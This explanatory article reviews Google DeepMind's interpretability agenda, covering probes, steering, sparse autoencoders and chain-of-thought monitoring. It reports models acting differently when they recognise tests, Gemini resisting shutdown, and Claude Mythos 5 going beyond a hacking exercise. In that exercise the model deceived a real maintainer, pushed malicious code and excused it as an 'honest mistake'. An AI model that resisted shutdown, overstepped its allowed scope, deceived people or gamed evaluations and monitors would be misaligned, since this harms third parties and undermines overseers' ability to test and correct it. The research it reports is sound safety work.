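# Google DeepMind's "How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?"

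## What the post is and what it builds on

*How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* is a research agenda from the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The team published it on 1 December 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Interpretability researchers try to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. The team believes that AGI could threaten humanity's survival, and in the post it describes how people with its skills could make that less likely and which areas of research this leads to.

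Neel Nanda, who runs the team, wrote the post with Josh Engels, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai, Callum McDougall, János Kramár and Lewis Smith. On the same day, they published a longer companion, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (the vision post), about how the team now does research. They kept the two separate because readers might accept their way of working but reject the areas they apply it to, and they hoped such readers would apply it to other areas. Readers have mostly argued about the way of working. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, an index of the team's posts, showed 39 comments on the vision post and one on this post in mid-2026.

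### The technical vocabulary

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are numbers set during training that determine what each layer does to its input. Its activations are the numbers the layers compute for a particular text. When Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, processes "How do I pick a lock?", each layer produces a list of several thousand activations for every token. The weights and activations together make up the model's internals. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

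A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. The usual kind is linear. It computes *w·a + b*, where *a* is a list of activations, *w* is a learned list of weights, and *b* is a learned constant, and it classifies the property as present if the result is above zero. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to distinguish test prompts from prompts that come from real use.

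Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's activations while it runs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the simplest way to make one. Researchers record the activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and on another such as "you are talking to a real user", then subtract the second set from the first to get a vector, *v*. Subtracting a multiple of *v* from the activations then pushes the model towards behaving as it would with a real user.

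A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break each list of activations into parts, approximating it as a sum *f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where the *d*s are learned directions and the *f*s measure how strongly each one is present. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many *f*s above zero at once, in the hope that each direction will match a concept a person could name. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two researchers supervised by the team, found directions that were active on the names of people and things the model could recall facts about. By steering with these directions, they could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have written "I don't know".

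The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. On a maths problem, the model might spend fifty sentences on a wrong approach, write "Wait, I'm not too sure about that", then check its work and start again. Anyone with the transcript can read the chain of thought, so it counts as a black-box source.

That last point is relevant to the post's title, which refers to interpretability *researchers*. The Google DeepMind team defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. The team says it used to do only work that both used internals and aimed to explain behaviour, but now takes on work that does either. For example, steering a model uses its internals but need not explain anything, while carefully reading a chain of thought may explain much of the model's behaviour without using its internals.

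### The turn away from reverse-engineering

The Google DeepMind team previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, recovering a full account of what a network computes from its weights and activations. Sparse autoencoders seemed a promising way to do this. In a 2024 progress update, the team's two main goals were to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. If the technique could break any activation into readable parts, much other work in the field would become easier.

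For months the team judged its progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the activations with a given number of active components. The scores improved, but nobody expected the error to reach zero, and nobody could say how useful a smaller error was or how small it had to be. In a talk the day after the two posts appeared, Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

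The team learned more once it asked what the technique was useful for. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a group that included six of the post's eight authors, tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier built on a few nameable components to avoid picking up accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse). To make the task harder, they added harmless requests that look harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous instruction. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

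The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder component could not fit the training data. A classifier using about twenty components could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. Smith and colleagues also ran a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It did worse than the probe on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information relevant to harm.

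Smith and colleagues say that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder may have worked as designed and had no such concept to find. They would not have changed course on this result alone, but other groups were getting similar results on other tasks, including removing knowledge from a model and steering it. The experiment's one success was that the autoencoder helped them spot accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could catch such flaws about as well.

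So the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but did not drop them. Nanda's rule of thumb is that these autoencoders work well when a researcher does not know what is going on and wants hypotheses, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

Disappointment with one tool is not enough to discredit the larger ambition, but the team has other reasons to doubt it. Its members think a network has some legible structure, which carries the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They believe the field's successes have all come from the legible part and almost nobody has made progress on the rest. Networks also compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes experiments on cause and effect harder to interpret. Models now produce long chains of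 thought and use tools over many steps, and most existing techniques work poorly on both. The same progress has made models more worth studying, since they now show behaviour that safety researchers could once only speculate about.

The team calls the old aim of complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and argues that the next researcher to choose a project will probably do more good working on something else. It does not claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible, and none of this shows that it is.

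### Theory of change, North Star, proxy task

After 2024, the team worried mainly that a research group can deceive itself by improving a metric for half a year without finding out whether the metric matters. To avoid this, it proposes tying each project to the outcome the project is meant to serve. A theory of change describes the steps by which research would lead to a better outcome. A North Star is an intermediate goal along the way that would matter for safety if reached. Since North Stars usually concern models that do not exist yet, researchers work on a proxy task, which is a task on today's models with a measurable result that tracks progress towards the North Star.

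The team's own worked example starts with the theory of change that people will want to know how well aligned future models are, meaning how far they pursue the goals their developers intend. People cannot learn this from a test if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The North Star is therefore to stop models acting differently when tested. For a proxy task, researchers take a current model that does act differently and try to suppress the behaviour, as researchers at the AI company Anthropic did with a steering vector on their model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

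In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues built a version of this task in which they knew the right answer beforehand. They trained a model on texts saying that it uses type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means it is being evaluated. Further training strengthened the habit. The finished model wrote more type hints in test settings than in deployment settings, a difference that is harmless and easy to count. Hua and colleagues then used a steering vector to make the model behave in tests as it did in deployment. They had made the vector from the original model, before any of this training, so the vector could not simply have encoded the habit they trained in.

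The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would change your mind about progress towards the North Star. For example, a lie detector that fires only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score well on a benchmark but miss every model that lies more carefully. In the worked example, the risk is that the vector carries some concept related to misconduct. Subtracting it could then cause bad behaviour that the model would never have shown in real use, and researchers would mistake that side effect for a real finding.

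The team's later work complicates this example. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reported that Gemini, the company's main model, can take undesired actions in a test even when its written reasoning calls the setting contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes makes such actions more frequent. Gemini had typically treated the setting as a puzzle to beat by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences. The North Star still applies, because a test is misleading if it shifts behaviour in either direction. But the proxy task becomes harder to score. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition of the test, misbehaviour rose, which could easily be read as a sign that the method worked. On some of Gemini's tests, a working method should reduce misbehaviour.

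The team also allows projects to start from curiosity instead of a theory of change, provided that researchers begin in a robustly useful setting and end with a proxy task to check what they believe they have found. A robustly useful setting is an area of study that looks valuable under several theories of change.

### The premise and the four routes

Neither black-box testing nor current interpretability can rule out deception in a model. An older, more ambitious case for interpretability held roughly that looking inside a model was the way to be sure of it, because a capable, deceptive model could give examiners the answers they wanted, but faking its computation would be much harder. However, networks represent many concepts in the same activations, and every current tool leaves part of those activations unexplained, so deception there could go undetected.

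Nanda had himself once hoped for full reverse-engineering. By July 2025, when he recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. Wiblin, the interviewer, described the change as going from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

The post turns that change of mind into a working premise. The Google DeepMind team holds that interpretability is very good at qualitative insight, including unexpected insight, but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore selects theories of change that can succeed without high-confidence explanations, and does not try to prove a system aligned. The record of sparse autoencoders fits this premise fairly well. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent is also compatible with it, because the probe detects harmful prompts accurately without explaining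 how the model arrives at anything. In a footnote to its plans for explaining misbehaviour, the team admits a limitation of this approach. Explaining one particular misdeed is easier than proving a model aligned, but it would not tell developers what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving them.

Four routes remain. Researchers can explain misbehaviour, by working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming (deliberately pursuing goals its developers do not want while hiding this from them) or only confused. They can help other safety work where it is weak, for instance by keeping tests informative when models recognise that they are being tested, or by finding out what a safety technique changed in a model. They can help developers get useful work out of a model they do not fully trust while preventing severely harmful actions, chiefly through monitoring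 that takes little compute and closer study of what the monitors flag. And they can use a model's internals to influence training, so that the model learns one solution rather than another from the same data. The team finds this last route exciting but sets a high bar for it, because developers would have to change their standard training systems to use it and can often get the result they want by improving the data.

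## What a model's internals offer that outside testing does not

The Google DeepMind team chooses projects by comparative advantage, meaning work that others would do less well or not at all. It lists five such advantages, and only one by definition requires studying a model's internals.

Working with internals covers reading activations with probes and changing them with steering vectors. Deep dives are long investigations of a single question about a model's behaviour, using whatever tools the question needs. A scientific mindset means holding several hypotheses about a messy phenomenon and trying to falsify them, which the team calls "hardly unique to interpretability". Qualitative insight is skill at finding the main factors behind a specific behaviour, and unsupervised discovery means finding hypotheses nobody had thought of. Sparse autoencoders can help with discovery, and so can reading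 transcripts. The team ran language models over Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts to flag anything strange, and the findings included the line "My trust in reality is fading".

The team's wider remit is work that uses a model's internals (white-box methods) or explains its behaviour. This covers every cell of this table except the bottom right.

| | Understanding or explaining | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
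| White-box | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing which activations led to an answer | "Model internals", such as steering and monitoring with probes |
| Black-box | Black-box interpretability, such as reading the chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

Most researchers on frontier models work in the bottom right cell. The white-box row is difficult to work in because outsiders cannot get the weights of models such as Claude or Gemini, and even inside Google DeepMind the more elaborate white-box methods are expensive to run on the largest models.

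### Why different failures matter

Google DeepMind justifies that cost by calling internals a source of "decorrelated tools", which fail in different cases from the usual ones. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's output misses 10% of harmful actions, and a probe misses 20%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(probe misses, given that the monitor missed).

If a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, a probe misses 20%, and their failures are unrelated, the two together miss 2% (0.1 × 0.2). If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, they still miss 10% together, and the probe adds nothing. A probe that missed 40% of harmful actions overall, but only a tenth of those the monitor missed, would reduce the combined figure to 1%.

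A decorrelated tool also has to be reasonably accurate, which is harder to establish than decorrelation. A coin toss, for example, is unrelated to any monitor and would catch half of what the others miss, but it would also flag half of all harmless actions.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report on that model, describes a test of 100 prompts. Each put the model in an invented workplace where it could misbehave, such as by deleting files that would incriminate it. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none, but in more than 80% of its responses it said the situation looked like a test.

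The researchers then picked fourteen directions in activation space that might represent this recognition. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." They subtracted *αv* from the activations at every token, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. They chose *α* by trial and error, since it had to be large enough to have an effect but not so large that the model produced gibberish.

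All fourteen directions made the model mention testing less often. Most left the rate of misconduct at zero or raised it to 1–5%, and the largest increases brought it to 8–9%. The "roughly 8%" that Google DeepMind cites is therefore at the top of the range.

The responses already showed that the test was compromised, because they usually mentioned that the scenario was a test. Steering made it possible to estimate how the model would have behaved if it had treated the scenario as real, which the responses alone could not show. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when one of the vectors was subtracted. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that a model's recognition of a test can affect its behavior even when it doesn't mention the test.

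Steering might have caused the misconduct instead of revealing it, since any strong steering could damage a model's judgement. To check, the researchers steered with ten random autoencoder directions, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. Mentions of testing fell less than with the chosen directions, and misconduct stayed at zero. This is good evidence that the chosen autoencoder directions didn't work by causing general damage. The evidence is weaker for the vectors made from prompt pairs, because the researchers had not scaled those to a common size. Google DeepMind credits the best result to one of these vectors.

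The other risk is that the chosen directions also carry a concept related to misconduct, and the random directions do not exclude this. It is less likely because none of the prompt pairs refers to good or bad conduct, but Anthropic says it cannot rule it out. The steered model also deleted the files without its usual deliberation, and Anthropic suggests that steering may have somewhat degraded its reasoning.

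The effect of steering varied considerably between tests. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, steering raised misconduct from zero to one or a few cases, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved on over 40%. On a test about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot from Sonnet 4.5's training reacted more strongly than the finished model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training brought some real improvement. The experiment gives fair reason to think that 0% was too low on the original test, but only a rough idea of the correct rate.

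### Evaluation awareness in later models

Anthropic later used the method on Claude Opus 4.5, and the problem it addresses has since grown. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. For Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge then scored whether recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. A count of affected transcripts does not replace that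 estimate, which the Sonnet 4.5 experiment tried to provide.

Open models allow a more systematic check. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used sixteen pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", to find a direction in each model's activations, and measured how well it separated benchmark questions from real conversations. The score was the chance that a random benchmark question ranked as more test-like than a random conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best layer in every model scored above 0.7, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

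The models almost never wrote about being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses received the lowest possible score for it. The internal reading also hardly predicted which responses would mention a test, since the correlation never reached 0.19 and a random direction had a higher peak in four of the six models. The two measures are decorrelated, but a noisy probe would produce the same pattern, and the figures alone aren't enough to rule that out.

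Steering gave clearer evidence that the direction is meaningful. In the four models where Heidari and colleagues tried it, pushing towards the "AI evaluator" side raised the score for writing about a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Pushing the other way did not reliably lower the score, but it was already close to zero. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether steering can suppress evaluation awareness, which is what a developer would want it to do. Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some steering strengths, so choosing *α* is still difficult in practice.

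### Probes and their cost

The case for using a model's internals for monitoring is largely that it takes less compute. A linear probe on *d* activations takes about 2*d* operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each activation. A second language model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N*, for the same reason. With *d* = 8,000 and *N* = 8 billion, the probe takes 16,000 operations per token and the second model takes 16 billion, a million times as many. The probe needs so few operations because the main model has already computed the activations.

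Google DeepMind proposes probes as the first layer in a series of monitors. A probe would screen all traffic, and a second model that needs more compute would check whatever the probe flags. If the probe in this example flagged 1% of the traffic, the average compute would be about 160 million operations per token, a hundredth of what running the second model on everything would take. The total depends almost entirely on how often the probe flags something, because the probe itself uses so little compute. The weakness is that the series cannot catch anything the probe misses, since the later monitors check only what it flags.

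The evidence is strongest for detecting misuse by users. The team cites work by Cunningham and colleagues as showing that monitors built on internals do well at detecting misuse of frontier models, and its own experiment on harmful prompts to Gemma 2 9B supports this. Misuse suits probes because the request for dangerous help is in the text, so people can usually label it. Good labels seem to matter a great deal. The team also cites Obeso and colleagues, who built a dataset specifically for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and got the best probes for it so far. Simple probes work less well on long texts, so the team recommends probes built from attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

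Deception by the model itself is harder to detect with a probe. The team calls a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues "a nice proof of concept", but it also reports serious conceptual problems with simple approaches. Researchers need examples of deception to train or test such a probe, and they often cannot tell whether a model's false statement is deception or a mistake. A probe could score well on staged lies without researchers knowing whether it works on real ones. If this problem can be overcome, probes may have an advantage besides using less compute. A small monitoring model may miss a subtle plan made by a much more capable model, whereas a probe works directly on the capable model's computation.

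The team claims only a modest role for itself in AI control, the branch of safety research that tries to get useful work from models that may be misaligned. Control researchers can usually test safeguards as a whole by measuring how well a capable model can defeat them, without a theory of how the model works internally. Safeguards that rely on internals are harder to test this way, so their contribution is also harder to judge.

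### Changing what a model learns

Researchers can also use a model's internals to influence what it learns from its training data. Sometimes the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a capable model might pick up hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when those hints are present. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the team, studied a proxy task for this problem. They tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data.

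Several ideas failed before they arrived at concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In CAFT, researchers find directions that represent the unwanted concept and remove them from the activations while fine-tuning runs. For a single direction *u* of length one, the operation is

*a′ = a − (a·u)u*.

The term *a·u* measures how strongly the concept is present, and the subtraction sets it to zero. Relying on the concept then doesn't help during fine-tuning, so the model tends to learn a solution that doesn't use it. Casademunt and Juang used CAFT to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts behaving badly in unrelated settings.

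Preventative steering does the reverse. Researchers add the unwanted direction during training, replacing *a* with *a + αv*, and stop adding it when people use the model. Because the added vector already pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour, training builds less of that push into the weights, and the vector's own push disappears when researchers remove it.

The team judges both methods against getting better data, which it calls an "extremely strong baseline." CAFT's proxy task rules out changes to the data, so success on it cannot show that CAFT beats better data when better data are available. The team therefore wants to focus on problems that data cannot easily fix, above all models that behave well in training but differently in deployment. It also expects any method of this kind to fail under enough training pressure. It is most hopeful about cases where two solutions are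 about equally easy to learn and a modest push can determine which one the model learns.

### How far reading gets

The team's own experience provides some of the best evidence against relying on internals. Its researchers call reading the chain of thought "remarkably convenient and powerful", and needed only that and some changes to the prompt to explain why a Gemini model had resisted being shut down. The best method for extracting information that a model contains but does not reveal was to write the first few words of its answer and let it continue. The Sonnet 4.5 work did use internals, but Nanda points out that it succeeded with a simple steering vector, and that years of more ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing.

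The team no longer thinks white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. Both can mislead, and the team now thinks rigour comes from trying to falsify hypotheses and combining evidence from several sources. On this view, examining internals is worthwhile only where reading what the model writes fails, so its value depends heavily on how long models keep writing down the reasoning that matters.

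### Written reasoning in 2026

There are signs that the chain of thought is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text (measured by perplexity), which is the main aim of the first stage of training. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can increase its control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, since a model that can reason without writing need not do so, but it concludes that models will become harder to monitor through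 their chain of thought as they scale.

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). This design passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform some 100 sequential steps of computation per token, but about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. Looping raises the number of steps per token, so the model can do more computation before it has to write anything.

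Training can also make the written reasoning misleading. The post warned that developers might cause this accidentally by putting training pressure on the content of the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic applying such pressure more than once. A model trained this way may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better, and later models that learn from its transcripts may do the same. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought.

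In one test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, researchers gave models the record of a task in which small steps to compromise research had already taken place, and let them continue the task. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 7% of cases, against 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and when it did, its output was much more likely to differ from its written reasoning. A monitor that read only the output would do badly in such cases, though one that read the reasoning might do well if the reasoning was honest.

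The chain of thought still has value, especially on hard tasks where a model needs more steps than it can take without writing them out. Google DeepMind expects a bigger problem when models start to reason in vectors, passing lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. Vectors can carry far more information. A token from a vocabulary of 256,000 carries at most 18 bits, while a vector of 8,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 128,000. The team thinks the field will probably make this change, and that developers would accept the loss of readable reasoning if performance improved enough. It considers a replacement for reading the chain of thought urgent, but finds the problem hard to study because it is unsure which of today's experimental models resemble the ones that will matter.

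One candidate replacement is to translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

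This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and a good reconstruction score also misled Google DeepMind's team about sparse autoencoders. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were useful. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without writing that it had, and the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Those agents did better than agents without the tool, sometimes even with no access to the model's training data.

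This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction score, though it comes from models that still reason in words. If a model reasoned in vectors, researchers could still check a translation by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changed as the translation implied, but they could no longer compare the translation with what the model had written.

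## Working out why a model misbehaved

Google DeepMind introduces its first route to safety with a hypothetical case in which a leading AI model writes a security hole into the code its developer uses for monitoring. The question is whether the model was scheming or only confused. If it was scheming, the developer should sound the alarm and look for the same problem in everything else the model does. If it was confused, the developer still has to prevent a repeat, but sounding the alarm would be a mistake and could make people slower to believe the next warning.

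A warning about a model needs evidence strong enough to justify costly action. That evidence is easy to get when the model misbehaves constantly. But a model that schemes while avoiding detection might misbehave only occasionally, and each incident could look like a mistake a harmless model would make. The team thinks careful investigation would help even if you expect alignment to fail and want AI development to slow down, because people need good evidence to respond properly to a warning.

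The team calls the underlying research "model biology", the study of the qualitative factors that drive a model's behaviour. The team prefers to study ordinary models but also accepts work on "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw.

### One incident or the whole model

It is easier to show that a model schemed once than to show that it is aligned, because the first takes enough evidence for one hypothesis about one event, while the second requires ruling out scheming in every situation the model could meet. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials of one situation. Its true rate of misbehaviour there is probably below 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials only about one time in twenty. But that figure doesn't apply to other situations, and it means little if the model recognised the trials as a test.

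The team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", so its approach doesn't cover a model that only seems aligned, which may have produced no incident to investigate. Investigators can still clear a model of one particular act, and the team nearly did so in its first case.

### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes how the team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command to get each maths problem, then submit its answers at the end. The third call returned a warning that the next call would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed and was shut down, it could never submit its answers.

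One hypothesis was that Gemini valued its own survival. The other was that its instructions conflicted and didn't make clear which took priority. The team varied the instructions and counted how often Gemini's next action was to run the command. If Gemini took another action first, that counted as a failure, even if it then complied. This measure was stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage.

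| Version of the test | Immediate compliance over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user tells the model in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user adds that this takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

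The team also read what Gemini wrote after the warning. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, its text also discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 samples each.

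The clarified message set the priority and also told the model to keep running the command. It included the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by doing nothing, which looked like resistance.

In Palisade's tests, some of OpenAI's reasoning models still resisted shutdown even when told that allowing it took priority over any other instruction. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the prompts it had written itself. The team reasonably takes this as more evidence that behaviour depends heavily on wording. But it also means that the 100% result applies to one successful wording, which the team doesn't claim would work elsewhere.

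Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, and developers usually intend it to carry more weight than the user's message, so confusion about priorities doesn't easily explain this result.

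### How much compliance proves

The clarified prompt is good evidence that unclear instructions helped cause the resistance. Whether it is also evidence against scheming depends on what a schemer would have done. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds of scheming afterwards = odds before × P(compliance if scheming) / P(compliance if confused).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator initially puts the chance that the model was scheming at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and thinks a confused model would comply after clarification 95% of the time. If a schemer would comply only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 0.05, and compliance lowers the chance of scheming to 0.6%. But a schemer might well comply, because defying a direct order would expose it. If it would comply 85% of the time, the ratio is 0.89, and compliance lowers the chance only to 9%.

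Running 1,000 episodes gives a precise rate of compliance, but it doesn't rule out scheming, because a schemer could comply every time to avoid exposure. Telling the model that it would be wiped doesn't rule out scheming either if the model thinks the whole setting is a puzzle. The better evidence against scheming is that Gemini resisted openly in earlier versions and wrote down why. The team reasonably concludes only that the environment gives little evidence for a survival drive, and doesn't rule out a mild one.

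A commenter on the team's write-up objected that the two hypotheses omit another explanation. A model with almost any goal can infer that it won't reach the goal if someone switches it off, so it may resist shutdown without having a survival drive or being confused. On this view, Gemini followed that logic but gave explicit instructions higher priority. The commenter added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might find.

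One of the investigators replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task the user just set is very different from having a goal that persists across tasks. If a sentence in the prompt reliably overrides the behaviour, developers can state limits in plain language and tell models that the limits come first. The commenter answered that a model could arrive at the same dangerous reasoning in every session, so the risk would be much the same without a persistent goal. They disagree mainly about whether written limits will keep working as models become more capable and their tasks get longer.

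### The 2026 cybertesting incident

An incident in July 2026 tested those limits on a much longer task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

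In the worst run, the model tried permitted means first and failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code and pressed the maintainer to accept it. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" while trying to put the code back. Nobody approved the change, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

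In its assessment of 23 October 2026, Anthropic asked what the runs revealed about the model's alignment. It examined the worst transcript in depth and then the other eight. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, the company rated it about as serious as an earlier incident involving the same model.

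One possible innocent explanation was that Mythos 5 believed the people it attacked were part of the exercise, since it had called them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its record into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or asked it about the maintainer directly.

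After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after sixteen it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the model said and what it did in three models, including Mythos 5.

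The model's arguments for its belief were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is little evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues counted fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the belief that the maintainer was simulated, and concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the maintainer was human and bad arguments would tend to favour the wrong answer. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did.

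Mythos 5 deceived people, but apparently to complete the task it had been set, not to pursue a hidden goal of its own. It also wasn't simply confused, since it could give the right answer when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but call their evidence for this indirect.

### How an innocent explanation failed

Anthropic had already accepted one innocent explanation that it later had to withdraw. In July 2026, it described three other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises, as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

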